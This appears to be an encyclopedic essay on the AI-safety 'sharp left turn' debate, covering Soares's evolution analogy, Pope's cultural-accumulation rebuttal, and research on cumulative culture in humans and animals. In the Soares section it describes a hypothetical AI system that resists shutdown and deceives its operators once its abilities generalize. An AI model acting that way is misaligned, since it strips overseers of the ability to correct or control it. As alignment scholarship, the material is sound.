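# Cultural accumulation as the explanation of humanity's break from evolutionary fitness, and whether machine learning repeats it

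## The sharp left turn and the comparison with human evolution

In AI safety research, a *sharp left turn* is a transition in which an AI system's capabilities start to generalize far beyond its training while its alignment does not. Alignment is the match between what a system pursues and what its designers intended. Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, introduced the phrase in June 2022 in *A central AI alignment problem*. He predicted that AI development would at some point take such a turn. His main example was human evolution, in which natural selection favoured only the spread of genes but produced a species that flies to the Moon and uses contraception.

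People have argued about the comparison ever since. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) replied that the human leap came from culture, which let people build on what earlier generations had learned, and that AI training has no comparable body of lost learning to recover. LessWrong, the forum that hosted much of the debate, lists two dozen posts on its *Sharp Left Turn* page, the latest from March 2026. Both sides reason from a single historical case, so much depends on what natural selection acts on, what a brain learns by itself, and how closely neural network training resembles either.

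### Selection, learning and training

*Inclusive genetic fitness* is an organism's success in spreading its genes through its own offspring and those of relatives, who carry copies of the same genes. A daughter shares half of her mother's genes and, on average, a quarter of those of her mother's full sister. An animal that gives up one offspring to keep three of her full sister's alive therefore increases her inclusive fitness, because three quarters is more than a half. Genes that lead to such behavior become more common even though no animal does the calculation.

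Natural selection makes a gene variant more common when its carriers raise more surviving young than others do. Suppose that one ape in ten carries a variant for a stronger liking for ripe fruit, and that carriers raise 1 per cent more surviving young than the rest. In the simplest model, the variant's share rises from 10 to 10.09 per cent in one generation. It takes about 440 generations to reach 90 per cent, or about 11,000 years at twenty-five years per generation. A slow process like this, which shapes a learner from outside, is called an *outer loop*.

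The ape, meanwhile, can learn within a day. If it eats an unfamiliar berry and is sick that night, it avoids that berry from then on, without any change to its genes. An *inner loop* is fast learning or reasoning of this kind, which happens inside something an outer loop has shaped. Selection affects the ape's learning only through the wiring of its brain, by favouring brains that treat nausea as bad and sweetness as good. *Biomimetic alignment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, stresses that such reward signals are built into the animal rather than supplied by the environment. They amount to guesses about which situations help an animal to survive or reproduce. A fish whose brain rewarded swimming toward bigger animals with sharp teeth would get better and better at it, but would soon be eaten.

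A current AI model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In training, a program feeds the model an example, such as the words "The capital of France is", and measures the error in the output. If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 60 per cent, the program calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have increased that probability, then shifts all the weights a little in the helpful direction. "Paris" might now get 61 per cent. This is a *gradient update*, an adjustment of a model's weights in the direction that lowers its training error or raises its reward. A long run of these updates, known as gradient descent, is the outer loop of AI training. The inner loop, if there is one, is whatever the model learns or works out while it runs, without any change to its weights.

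Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, compare the two outer loops in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that natural selection and gradient descent both blindly adjust internal parts until the outward behaviour is right. But natural selection was limited to a genome of 3 billion DNA bases, around 750 megabytes, and added only a handful of bits per generation. Gradient descent sets every weight directly, and they estimate that it can learn far more from a thousand batches of text than natural selection adds to the genome in a thousand generations.

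They do not take this difference as good news. In their view, humans are sometimes honest partly because the genetic channel is narrow, and genes that build a real friend are simpler than genes that encode a complete guide to faking friendship. Gradient descent has room for the guide. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a critical reply to the book, holds that training a model for a particular task is more like selective breeding than natural selection.

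*Distribution shift* means a difference between the situations that shaped a learner and those it now meets. A taste for sweetness led apes to ripe fruit, and the same taste leads their descendants to soft drinks in a supermarket. Yudkowsky described the worrying version for AI in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of dangers. Developers can safely train a system only while it is too weak to do great harm, so whatever alignment they instil has to survive the move to conditions in which the system could do such harm. They can't practise under those conditions first, because failures there would be the catastrophe. A rise in intelligence is itself a distribution shift, since it opens up options that the system never had before.

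### Soares's argument

Soares starts with apes, which eat because they are hungry and have sex because it feels good. They lack the abstract reasoning needed to do either for the sake of their genes. This did no harm in their environment, because apes that followed their appetites tended to leave descendants. Hunger and desire were proxies for fitness, correlated with it closely enough for selection to favour them. Yudkowsky had made the same point in an older essay, now on the site Read the Sequences, where he observed that human brains do not check whether sex will lead to reproduction before making it pleasurable.

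Human abilities then spread into fields that selection had never touched. Humans landed on the Moon without first undergoing many generations of selection for rocket engineering. Soares also points to measures that already applied to other animals, such as airspeed, altitude and carrying capacity. People with machines far surpassed other animals on all of them, a sharp break in the trend on an evolutionary timescale.

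By that time people could reason about fitness too. They might have begun to eat and mate by calculation. What they did was invent condoms, and they would fight anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of a good meal. Clever people, Soares remarks, are eager for more accurate beliefs and show no such eagerness to replace their appetites with deliberate gene-spreading. (How far human behaviour has really come away from fitness is itself in dispute.)

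He expects AI training to follow the same pattern and illustrates this with a fictional company called OpenMind, whose systems learn in video games and simulations. The systems pursue objectives that the staff describe in plain English, let certain characters remove them from a game, avoid strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft, and answer moral questions as well as other questions. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then one system's abilities begin to carry over to domains far from its training. Its earlier training against wishful thinking also carries over, because it was training in how to reason well, but its training to accept shutdown does not. The system starts to avoid shutdown and to deceive its operators when that is useful.

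Soares gives OpenMind's good early results very little weight. He notes that chimps follow human cues more easily than squirrels do, but this is hardly a reason to think that an enhanced chimp would be readier than an enhanced squirrel to give up hunger and eat purely for fitness. He admits that this is inconvenient for his model, because people have already seen most of the advance evidence he expects, so sceptics may stay sceptical until it is too late. He says a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could AI systems that pass certain thresholds of capability with no sharp left turn. He does not specify the thresholds but hopes to recognise them when he sees them. This makes the prediction hard to test on AI systems, and the argument then relies on the human case more than it comfortably can on a single example.

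Soares also distinguishes his idea from *recursive self-improvement*, which many people would think of first. In that process, an AI system redesigns itself, the improved system does so again, and so on. He says this is one way to take a sharp left turn, but he is thinking of the kind of general intelligence that humans have and chimps lack. Humans outstripped the other animals without ever understanding their own brains well enough to rebuild them.

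Soares says people usually give him several answers, one of which is that humans may have beaten the rest of the ecosystem simply through "the invention of culture", so that nothing embedded in the culture we already have could beat us. Two others are that natural selection was not a very intelligent designer and that perhaps humans were not so far above the trend. He does not argue against them, and remarks only that people who do not believe in the hard problem are sure not to tackle it. This version of the cultural explanation differs a little from Pope's, which concerns the mechanics of training more than whether an AI system could outdo a civilization, but the essay that launched the debate still leaves the cultural explanation unanswered.

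### Why skill would carry over and goals would not

Soares supports the prediction with a mechanism as well as the resemblance to human evolution. Good reasoning, he says, forms something like an "attractor well", which learners fall into from many starting points. If one system is trained on chemistry and another on freight logistics, both are rewarded for accurate beliefs and plans that work. Their lessons agree because the same logic underlies them, much as the same laws of arithmetic apply whenever apples are pooled or shared out. But the well does not determine what goals the reasoning serves, and nothing of similar strength pulls those goals toward what the designers want.

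*AGI Ruin* attributes the asymmetry to feedback. A wrong belief yields wrong predictions, which a gradient update can correct, but a goal that matches the designers' goal on every training case and differs from it elsewhere produces no training error to correct. For example, a delivery robot that pursues "parcels at the address on file" scores the same as one that pursues "parcels in the customer's hands" until a customer moves house. Yudkowsky's conclusion, "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far," became the debate's slogan. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a 2025 review by Steven Byrnes, describes Soares's essay as an elaboration of a point in Yudkowsky's list.

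Soares argues that gains in capability are liable to break a system's existing alignment as well as outpace it. A capable system with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on, he says, and that reason works against any training to accept shutdown.

The argument for a sharp left turn does not depend on human evolution. It assumes that capable learners converge on the same good ways of thinking, while their goals can vary freely. If so, the prediction holds for any sufficiently capable learner; if not, facts about human contraception can't rescue the argument. Human evolution adds an actual example, "the only case we know about" in Yudkowsky's words. Its value as evidence depends on whether the same causes will operate in machine learning. Soares concedes that human designers, unlike natural selection, can foresee the problem and adjust their training. He grants that this gives them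 better odds, though he does not think that current proposals make good use of the advantage.

### A capability claim and a goal claim

The comparison with evolution combines two claims. The *capability claim* is that a learner's abilities at some point leap far beyond what the outer loop had been building into it. The *goal claim* is that the learner's goals stop matching the outer loop's target when conditions change.

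A leap in capabilities and a break from evolutionary fitness can each happen without the other. Imagine an island of apes that natural selection has shaped much as it shaped our ancestors. In one history, they learn to farm, write and build engines within a few thousand years, and they use these skills to raise more young. They happen to enjoy mating only when it might produce offspring, so condoms don't appeal to them. Their behavior still serves fitness despite the leap in capabilities. In another history, they never get beyond cracking nuts with stones, but a bird brings the seeds of a shrub whose sweet berries make any ape that eats them infertile. The apes gorge on the berries, which taste the way good food has always tasted, and births collapse. The distribution shift is enough to break the link between behavior and fitness, even though the apes haven't become any cleverer.

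AI systems, too, could gain new capabilities without departing from their intended goals, or depart from those goals without gaining new capabilities. An office scheduling assistant might prove able to design vaccines and still do exactly what its operators intended. Or it might remain a mediocre scheduler but fill the week with unwanted meetings once it moves to an office with different habits, because full calendars went along with satisfied users in training.

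Even in Yudkowsky's account, humans broke with evolutionary fitness long after their capabilities began to take off. He writes that they did not break with it when they took up farming, roughly 40,000 years into a 50,000-year takeoff. The break came late and suddenly, when technology, including contraception, arrived very quickly by the standards of natural selection, and people had begun to reflect on themselves more and to be "programmed a lot more by cultural evolution". The original argument therefore already includes culture as one of the reasons human drives stopped matching reproductive success.

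The goal claim covers conduct as well as motive, and the two can have different histories. On Soares's account, no ape ever had fitness as a goal, but the apes' motives used to produce conduct that promoted it, and the same motives later stopped doing so. His later writing is mostly about motive. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, from October 2022, he asks whether you would accept being killed and replaced by something that used your atoms to spread your genes as much as physically possible. *A lot of people want kids*, another part of the 2025 supplement, describes an imaginary treatment that replaces all of a child's DNA with other molecular machinery and leaves the child healthier and otherwise unchanged. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that parents would come to accept it, which would show that people love their children and care little for their genes. These thought experiments are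 about what people want. They don't explain how humans became so capable, so someone could accept them fully and still deny that AI capabilities will leap.

The cultural explanation has a similar limit. Culture may well explain how humanity came to have rubber factories, but it doesn't explain why people used them to make condoms instead of using them only to support larger families. That depends on human drives and how fast selection can alter them.

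## The 2023 reply, premise by premise

Pope published his reply to Soares on 11 April 2023, and it won first prize in an essay contest on AI that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, held that year. Most of the reply concerns capability. The argument comes down to four premises:

1. In most animals, what an individual learns during its life dies with it, and only genes carry information to the next generation.
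2. Human culture lets each generation pass on part of what it has learned.
3. Learning within a lifetime is so much faster than natural selection that passing some of it on is enough to explain the human jump in capability.
4. AI training has no comparable gap between a slow outer loop and a fast inner loop whose results keep vanishing.

Pope concludes that human evolution is no evidence about how suddenly AI systems will gain abilities. He also gives a shorter argument about goals, which rests on different grounds.

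### Learning that dies with the learner

In Pope's picture of ordinary animal evolution, each generation takes billions of steps of learning and then dies, while natural selection takes one small step. A badger may spend years working out which farms leave their feed bins open, but a badger born the spring after its death has to start from nothing. All that lasts is a slight shift in which genes are common.

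Now suppose a woman discovers that soaking a bitter root for three days makes it safe to eat. She teaches her children, who have the rest of their lives to build on this and discover that the soaked root keeps all winter if they dry it. Their own children start out knowing both things. Pope compares this to knowledge distillation, a technique in which one AI model learns from the outputs of another. The older generation supplies the younger one with better training data.

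Pope thinks that ancestral brains improved smoothly, but that this made little difference as long as what each person learned was lost when they died. He attributes the breadth of human ability to the growing range of things people could learn from one another, whereas Soares attributes it to general intelligence. If Pope is right, human history contains no example of a mind suddenly becoming general, which is what Soares uses that history to illustrate.

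The first premise is too strong as Pope wrote it, because many animals learn from each other. He put it more carefully in a later exchange with a critic. Young songbirds learn the local song from their elders, but the amount they learn stays about the same from one generation to the next. This learning gives every generation the same head start, so it doesn't speed up progress. Fast learning speeds up progress only once the volume of inherited knowledge can keep growing. So the argument needs *cumulative culture*, which is knowledge that people pass on socially and improve over generations until no individual could have invented it alone.

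### The arithmetic of accumulation

Pope supports his claim about speed with a rough calculation. He assumes that a brain makes two updates per second, which he considers conservative, and that a generation lasts twenty years, or about 631 million seconds. One brain therefore makes roughly 1.2 billion updates while natural selection takes a single step. He then supposes that only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns becomes a lasting part of culture. That leaves about 120,000 updates per generation, so he concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution.

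Pope's calculation treats one brain update as equal to one generation of natural selection. He thinks this is generous to the other side, because a brain update probably gathers more information than a generation of selection does. He offers no measurement, though, and the two are hard to compare. A brain update might be a tiny correction after a misjudged step on the stairs, while a generation of selection involves every birth and death in a population and acts on many gene variants at once. If a generation of selection were worth 1,000 brain updates, culture's advantage would shrink from 120,000 to 120.

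*Retention*, the fraction of what an inner loop learns that outlives the learner, is also a guess here. Culture would be about 1,200 times faster than selection if retention were one part in a million, and about level with it at one part in a billion. It is also unclear what should count as retained. Every child has to learn again much of what earlier children's brains learned, such as how to walk or recognise faces. A village that teaches its children everything it knows but discovers nothing has high retention, yet makes no progress. Progress depends on how much each generation adds to what it inherited, minus what it forgets, and the number of brain updates doesn't measure that.

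Pope's third premise holds even if his ratio is much too high. At 120 to one, a thousand years of culture would still match 120,000 years of selection, which would look like a leap in the archaeological record. So the calculation makes a cultural leap plausible, but it can't establish how big the leap should be, or why it happened when it did and in one lineage of apes. Pope is also inconsistent about the figure. Defending the post later, he cited about nine orders of magnitude, a factor of a billion, but that is the ratio before his own allowance for forgetting, which lowers it by four orders of magnitude.

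### Why AI training is supposed to be different

In an AI project that actually copied evolution, the developer would design a learning program, start thousands of copies with blank memories, and let each copy learn for billions of steps. The developer would then score the copies, delete them all, make one small change to the design, and begin again. If the copies ever found a way to leave useful notes for their successors, progress would speed up sharply. Pope agrees, writing that such a process would "necessarily" take a sharp left turn.

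Real developers, he says, instead spend most of their computing power on gradient updates to one large model, and they keep the result. They may try out settings on small models first, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, but these trials use little computing power compared with the final run. Pope says the field has already applied the sharp left turn to its AI systems, because it doesn't throw the learning away.

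He concedes that training each new model from scratch wastes the computation that went into the previous one. He thinks the loss is small, because each leading model uses so much more computation than the one before. If each uses ten times as much, all the earlier models together used about 11 per cent as much as the newest (a tenth plus a hundredth plus a thousandth, and so on). Even if each used only twice as much, perfect reuse would at most double the computation available to the newest model, which is far short of a factor of 100,000.

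Pope lists three conditions under which a developer would repeat the human jump, including an inner loop with about a billion times the resources of the outer one. He doubts that any sane developer would create these conditions, but he accepts that AI progress could become very fast in other ways, such as through AI systems that do AI research. He therefore concludes, more narrowly than some readers thought, that a sudden jump remains possible but that anyone who predicts one has to argue for it from how AI development works.

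### People today as a fresh training run

Pope explains contraception with a separate argument, which he had made at greater length in earlier posts. In the usual comparison, natural selection trained humans in the ancestral environment, and they were then deployed in the modern one, where their behaviour stopped serving fitness. Pope replies that no human went through both stages. Each person starts with a new brain and learns from birth, through reward signals and errors in predicting sensory input. Natural selection supplies the learning equipment, but what a person ends up wanting depends heavily on the environment they learn in.

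The worry about AI is that a single trained model will behave well in testing and badly in use. Pope says the contrast between ancestral and modern humans isn't an example of that. If identical twins were separated at birth, and one grew up in a band of foragers and the other in Seoul, the first might want a large family and a reputation as a hunter, while the second might want a flat near the office and perhaps one child. Nobody would describe the second twin as the first one malfunctioning in a city. In machine-learning terms, the twins are like two models with the same design trained on different data, which we would expect to behave differently.

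This argument doesn't depend on how fast culture accumulates. Even if knowledge had never accumulated, a change in climate could have given later generations a different diet and different dangers, and those generations would still have been fresh training runs in a new environment. The argument bears on the goal claim, while Pope's argument about accumulation bears on the capability claim.

The argument about goals has some gaps, because some changes of environment happen within a single life. Many of the women who took the contraceptive pill in the 1960s had grown up before it existed. Their desires had formed before they had this option, which looks a good deal like deployment. Pope could answer that the brain never stops training, since he describes people as learning continuously throughout their lives. But then an AI system that kept learning after its release would be in the same position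 as those women, so the comparison would apply again.

The brain's reward circuitry also passed almost unchanged from the ancestral environment to the modern one, so people born today still learn from a taste for sweetness that natural selection tuned to fruit. A developer could cause the same problem by taking a reward signal that worked well in one setting and using it in another, even to train a new model from scratch.

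Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, answered Pope's post at length and asked why its argument should reassure anyone. He argued that if a system's values depend so much on its data and training conditions, developers have to get the values right again each time they train a more capable system on new data with new techniques. Pope found this baffling and asked where else a system's alignment would come from, since programmers choose the data and conditions that produce it. The two men are partly addressing different questions. If Pope's argument works, human history is no longer an example of a trained mind that went wrong in deployment. The argument gives no reason to expect the next training run to produce the intended goals, and Pope doesn't claim that it does.

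### Earlier versions of the argument

Before Pope's post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano had already suggested that evolution was a special case. He argued in a 2018 blog post that natural selection had hardly been favouring the abilities that later made humans so powerful. A chimpanzee gains little from a talent for technology, science or accumulating culture, so simple changes that would have made chimps much better at these things may have been available without being selected. Selection doesn't favour a trait for its benefits to distant descendants. It also acts on individuals, who barely benefit from passing on what they know, even though the group may benefit enormously. AI developers, by contrast, favour useful systems at every stage, so Christiano expected usefulness to rise without a comparable jump.

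The underlying idea is that a process tends to improve smoothly on whatever it selects for and can jump on everything else. A reader of a later essay on the subject illustrated this with a physicist who takes up abstract algebra in order to study relativity and learns it very quickly, thanks to years of physics. The physicist's ability in algebra would leap suddenly, while their progress in physics would look normal.

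The AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote that later essay and, according to the short wiki entry *Changing selection pressures argument*, also named Christiano's argument. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), Ngo gave a 50 per cent chance that simple changes would make chimps or other animals much better at accumulating culture. As for why other species lack advanced culture, he gave 45 per cent to Christiano's explanation, that selection never directly favoured it, and 15 per cent to the possibility that such skills are too complex for those species to acquire.

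The other 40 per cent went to the possibility that culture is of little use to an animal until its other mental abilities are well developed. This would be a problem for Christiano's argument. If each learner has a 90 per cent chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill survives for about ten learners on average. At 95 per cent, it survives for about twenty. A small improvement in memory or attention can therefore double how long a skill lasts. Culture could then have taken off abruptly even if selection had favoured it all along, and AI abilities might have similar thresholds.

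Ngo was also unsure that AI developers would do much better than natural selection. He gave only a 30 per cent chance that they would continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement. He pointed out that the field dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about the limits of early ones. He also suspected that nobody would have predicted huge gains from cultural learning in chimpanzees before seeing an example. The commenter with the physics illustration replied that developers don't need to be clever, because even clumsy developers will choose the more useful systems, whereas natural selection was not selecting for culture.

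Ngo called his percentages very rough and said that writing the essay had moved him only slightly towards expecting very fast progress. His readers disagreed about which answer to his first question would favour such progress. Still, Ngo's doubt about developers also applies to Pope. Pope's claim that AI training has no vast untapped reserve is partly a claim about what researchers have not yet noticed.

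Christiano blames what selection favoured, whereas Pope blames the loss of learning at death. A developer could avoid the first problem and still have the second by always choosing the most useful model but then discarding everything it learned while in use.

Culture became prominent in the discussion in 2021, in comments on Yudkowsky and Christiano's (2021) debate about the 2018 post. One commenter cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues in *The Secret of Our Success* that people without the knowledge passed down to them are not much more intelligent than other apes. Another applied the idea to AI, arguing that starting to accumulate knowledge makes an enormous difference, but accumulating it slightly faster does not. The commenter concluded that a machine that builds on knowledge a little faster than people do would join the existing economy as a very productive worker rather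 than found its own civilization.

That is close to Pope's argument without the arithmetic. One difference is that Henrich thinks culture and genes drove each other. In his account, more know-how favoured brains better at learning it, and those brains produced more know-how. Pope says evolution changed the brain's architecture very little while culture carried humans far beyond their ancestors. The two accounts are compatible only if most of the feedback Henrich describes was over before the rise Pope has in mind.

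### How much an explained precedent is worth

If we understand what caused the human jump, and that cause is absent from AI development, Pope sees no reason to mention evolution at all in forecasts of AI progress, even as an illustration. He compares this to a hypothetical firm, EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes exploded, leading someone to worry that other makers' cars will explode too. An investigation finds that insane space clowns ran EVO-Inc. and fitted its cars with armed landmines as hubcaps. Pope says other car makers can learn almost nothing from this, because the explosions had a specific cause that nobody else is going to copy.

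Mowshowitz objected that forecasters constantly reason from past cases whose causes differ somewhat from the case at hand, and that Pope's standard would rule out most of this reasoning. He thought even the clown example could be informative. If the firm with the landmines had dominated the market and built the best cars in the world, he wrote, that would be some evidence of how far to trust companies to notice obvious dangers.

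His main objection is that the abruptness of human history must be at least weak evidence for a sharp left turn in AI. Suppose civilization had instead developed slowly and steadily over millions of years, and people today consciously tried to spread their genes. Anyone who learned this would worry less about a sharp left turn. It would be inconsistent to count that history as evidence against one without counting the actual history as evidence for it.

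On Soares's view, learners have some general tendency to leap, and the human leap would have been very unlikely without it. Pope replied that the leap was almost certain with or without that tendency, because cumulative culture was bound to advance faster than genes. He called Mowshowitz's gradual world nearly impossible and said it would contradict almost all his models of how such processes gain capabilities.

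Both of them can be right, as a small calculation shows. Say that someone starts out giving a 20 per cent chance to a general tendency to leap, and is sure that such a tendency would have produced a leap in humans. What the human leap then does to that 20 per cent depends on how likely a leap was without the tendency:

| Chance of a human leap without any general tendency | Belief in the tendency after seeing the leap |
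|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 71 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 33 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 20.2 per cent |

In every row, a gradual history would have reduced the belief to zero. So Mowshowitz is right that the actual history is some evidence for the belief, but if Pope's explanation is as good as he thinks, it raises the belief by a fifth of a percentage point. Christiano had made the same point in the 2018 post that he and Yudkowsky debated. He wrote that the more probable his explanation of the human leap was to begin with, the less we can learn from the leap about intelligence in general.

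The dispute is then about which row applies, and here Pope, who is nearly certain, seems overconfident. He built his explanation already knowing the outcome. Ngo doubted that anyone would have predicted the success of culture in advance, and Mowshowitz similarly argued that the causes are not obvious to most people until they have seen the result. Pope's explanation may still be true, but hindsight is a reason to hold it with less confidence until independent evidence supports it. That evidence would have to come from the study of culture and evolution themselves.

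The precedent therefore keeps weight in proportion to the doubt about the explanation. Someone who is 85 per cent sure of each of Pope's four premises, and treats them as independent, should be about 52 per cent sure that all four are true. That leaves a 48 per cent chance that at least one is false, in which case the human leap is about as strong a precedent as it was before Pope wrote. The premises aren't independent, so the figure is only a guide. Still, reducing the doubt to around a tenth would take about 97 per cent confidence in each premise.

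Yudkowsky raised a different objection in his comments on Christiano's post, calling Christiano's reasoning an argument from ignorance. Christiano says that circumstances were different for evolution, then falls back on the assumption that progress is normally smooth. Yudkowsky replied that we do know that natural selection added a modest number of genes to an animal much like a chimp, and that its descendants built nuclear plants. He concluded that, whatever selection had been favouring, there must be designs for minds in which a small change brings a very wide range of abilities. This argument would hold even if Christiano's explanation were correct. It has less force against Pope, who credits culture with most of that range, so the disagreement there is about how much a human brain can do without culture.

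Even if all four premises are true, the human case is still evidence of what can happen when a fast learner sits inside a slow outer loop and what it learns begins to persist. Pope regards the lessons that carry over to AI as mostly trivial, for example that more optimization brings faster progress and that human-level general intelligence is possible. But he also says that a training process built like evolution would necessarily have a sharp left turn once its learners could build on one another's work. His own argument therefore implies that the human precedent is relevant to any AI system that comes to have that structure.

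## Cumulative culture and the human jump in capability

Two of Pope's premises are that other animals' learning dies with them, or at least does not accumulate, and that humans became able to build on what others learned. Biologists, psychologists and archaeologists have studied both for decades, mostly without AI in mind, and the history they describe is more complicated than Pope's.

### What makes culture cumulative

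According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the psychologist Michael Tomasello and two colleagues introduced the term *cumulative culture* in 1993 to explain why human and animal cultures differ so starkly. In Tomasello's account, someone invents a crude version of a tool or practice and a later user improves it. Others adopt the improvement, perhaps keeping it unchanged for generations, until someone improves it again. Researchers call this the ratchet effect, after the toothed wheel that turns only one way.

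Definitions have multiplied since then. Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, reduced them to four conditions:

1. An individual's behaviour changes, usually because it has learned something by itself.
2. Others pick up the new behaviour from it.
3. The new behaviour works better than the old one.
4. All this happens again and again, so that performance keeps improving.

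Social learning alone meets only the second condition. Meerkat pups learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs provided by experimenters. This could become a lasting tradition, but no meerkat improves on it. Fashions in first names change constantly, but the changes aren't improvements. Passing on more is not enough either if animals never improve what they pass on.

Many researchers add that the result must be beyond what any individual could invent alone. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who pioneered mathematical models of culture, pointed out that the same kind of brain lets the !Kung find water and make arrow poison in the Kalahari and lets the Inuit live on Arctic ice. Neither people could work all this out from scratch in one lifetime. Mesoudi and Thornton leave this requirement out of their four conditions, and separately list some features that researchers have so far found only in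 humans. Human inventions depend on earlier ones, branch and recombine, and people put them to new uses. Inventions also create new goals. Cars, for example, gave manufacturers a reason to look for better rubber tyres.

In the third condition, "better" means better by the learners' own tastes and judgement. A cultural trait can therefore keep improving by that standard while reducing the number of surviving children people have.

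### Evidence from the laboratory

In 2007 Esther Herrmann, Tomasello and colleagues gave a series of mental tests to 105 children, aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Children and chimpanzees did about equally well on problems with objects, quantities and space. The children did better on social tasks, above all in copying a solution they had just watched. The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?* goes further, describing social learning as the only capacity in which the children did better.

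This roughly fits Pope's argument. Before children have absorbed much culture, they don't seem to reason about the physical world much better than apes do, but they are already better at learning from others. The comparison was a little unfair to the apes, who had to learn from a demonstrator of another species. It is also weak evidence about adults, because a two-year-old's brain is still developing and an innate advantage in reasoning could appear later.

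Other experimenters try to produce a small ratchet with *transmission chains*, in which each participant works on a problem and then passes something on to the next. In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues asked people to make a wheel roll faster down a track by sliding four weights along its spokes. Each person had five attempts and could see the last two settings that the previous person had tried. The wheels got faster along chains of five people, as each person kept what worked and changed it a little, but those at the end understood the physics no better than those at the start.

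*Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of this research, concludes that selective copying of successful solutions can be enough for improvement, and that improvement is more likely when people can teach or talk, and in groups that are larger or only partly connected. So a population can become more capable without its members' understanding improving, which counts against Soares's assumption that a leap in ability needs a leap in general intelligence. But the participants were adults who had grown up with machines and schools, and the experimenters gave them a clear goal and a measurement of speed. As the Encyclopedia notes, the results also don't rule out a role for causal reasoning.

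Cumulative culture can also preserve useless practices. In *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions*, Saral, Singh and colleagues (2026) had participants develop a solution over several trials and pass instructions to the next person. The experimenters varied how the task looked. Wasteful solutions that did nothing could arise and survive because they appealed to people. The researchers see the same process behind bloodletting and divination. If so, how much a culture retains is a poor measure of how much it has learned.

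### Tasmania

A commenter in the 2021 debate about Christiano's argument brought up a book by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who developed an influential model of how skills build up or decay. In the model, each learner tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most fall short, but occasionally a lucky guess or mistake produces something better than the original.

Suppose that one learner in 200 matches or surpasses the master. Among 1,000 learners, there is a 99.3 per cent chance that at least one will do so. Among 100 learners the chance is 39 per cent, so in most generations the best learner falls short of the master. People with identical brains and equally good teachers can therefore gain or lose a technology depending only on how many of them there are. In Henrich's equations, each tenfold increase in the number of learners adds about the same benefit.

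Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Its people later lost some of their more complex tools, and Henrich argued that too few of them remained to keep up the skills. The anthropologist Dwight Read disputed this in 2006, arguing that the simpler tools may have suited the way Tasmanians lived. In 2016, Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued more generally that the evidence from past and recent foragers doesn't support a link between large populations and complex technology. Tasmania is a single case with several possible explanations, so it is weak evidence on its own. The model is still useful because it shows how cumulative culture could begin abruptly. If a growing population crosses the threshold at which skills stop decaying, knowledge starts to build up even though nobody has become better at passing it on.

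### Tools that one person could not have worked out

Archaeologists can't watch ancient people learn, so they look for tools too elaborate for one person to have devised. In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity*, Paige and Perreault (2024) counted the steps needed to make stone tools of different ages. According to Scientific American, a sharpened flake made in Ethiopia 2.6 million years ago took three steps, and a blade made in Finland about 10,000 years ago took nineteen.

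To estimate how complex tools can get without cumulative culture, Paige and Perreault looked at the tools of living primates, stone tools made by people who had never worked stone before, and randomly struck flakes. These took one to six steps to make, according to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024). Ancient tools stayed within that range until about 1.8 million years ago. Tools from the next 1.2 million years took four to seven steps, and those made after about 600,000 years ago took five to eighteen.

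The sample is small for such a long period, with 62 toolmaking sequences from 57 sites according to ScienceAlert's *a critical boom in technology*, and it covers only stone tools. Cord, hides and most wooden tools have rotted away, and knowledge about them might have begun to build up earlier. But other evidence fits the date. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* places the earliest cumulative culture between about 750,000 and 125,000 years ago, partly because people then began to fix stone points to wooden shafts. This often requires an adhesive and is very hard to learn just by watching.

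In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) searched the African record of the Oldowan, the earliest well-defined stone industry, for gaps long enough to suggest that toolmakers had lost the knowledge, and found none. If toolmakers did learn from one another throughout, they preserved the skill for about a million years but barely improved it. The tools were simple enough that toolmakers might instead have kept reinventing them. Either way, the survival of some knowledge was not enough to produce a rapid rise in capability.

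A start 600,000 years ago also predates our species, and perhaps the split between our ancestors and the Neanderthals. Pope's explanation doesn't depend on *Homo sapiens* being the first to build on inherited knowledge, but it does have to account for why the rise took so long to become dramatic.

### Animals that learn what they did not invent

Some animal traditions last for many generations, and a few of them improve. *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture* reports that chimpanzees have cracked nuts with stone hammers for over 4,000 years. It also describes bighorn sheep that people moved into areas where earlier herds had died out. The sheep didn't migrate at first, but over several generations they began to follow the spring grass uphill, going further and getting better at finding the higher pastures.

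Homing pigeons meet all four of Mesoudi and Thornton's conditions. In an experiment they describe, one bird learned a route home over twelve flights and then flew it twelve times with an inexperienced partner. The experimenters then replaced the more experienced bird with another novice, and continued this way for five "generations". These chains ended up with shorter routes than single birds or fixed pairs that kept flying the same route. But once the birds fly straight home, they can't shorten the route any further, and a single pigeon could in principle have found that route.

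Sceptics therefore drew a different distinction between human and animal culture. According to one view, the *zone of latent solutions* hypothesis, apes acquire only skills that each of them could have invented alone, and seeing others merely draws their attention to the right place or object. Two experiments published on the same day in March 2024 tested whether animals can learn skills they could not have invented alone.

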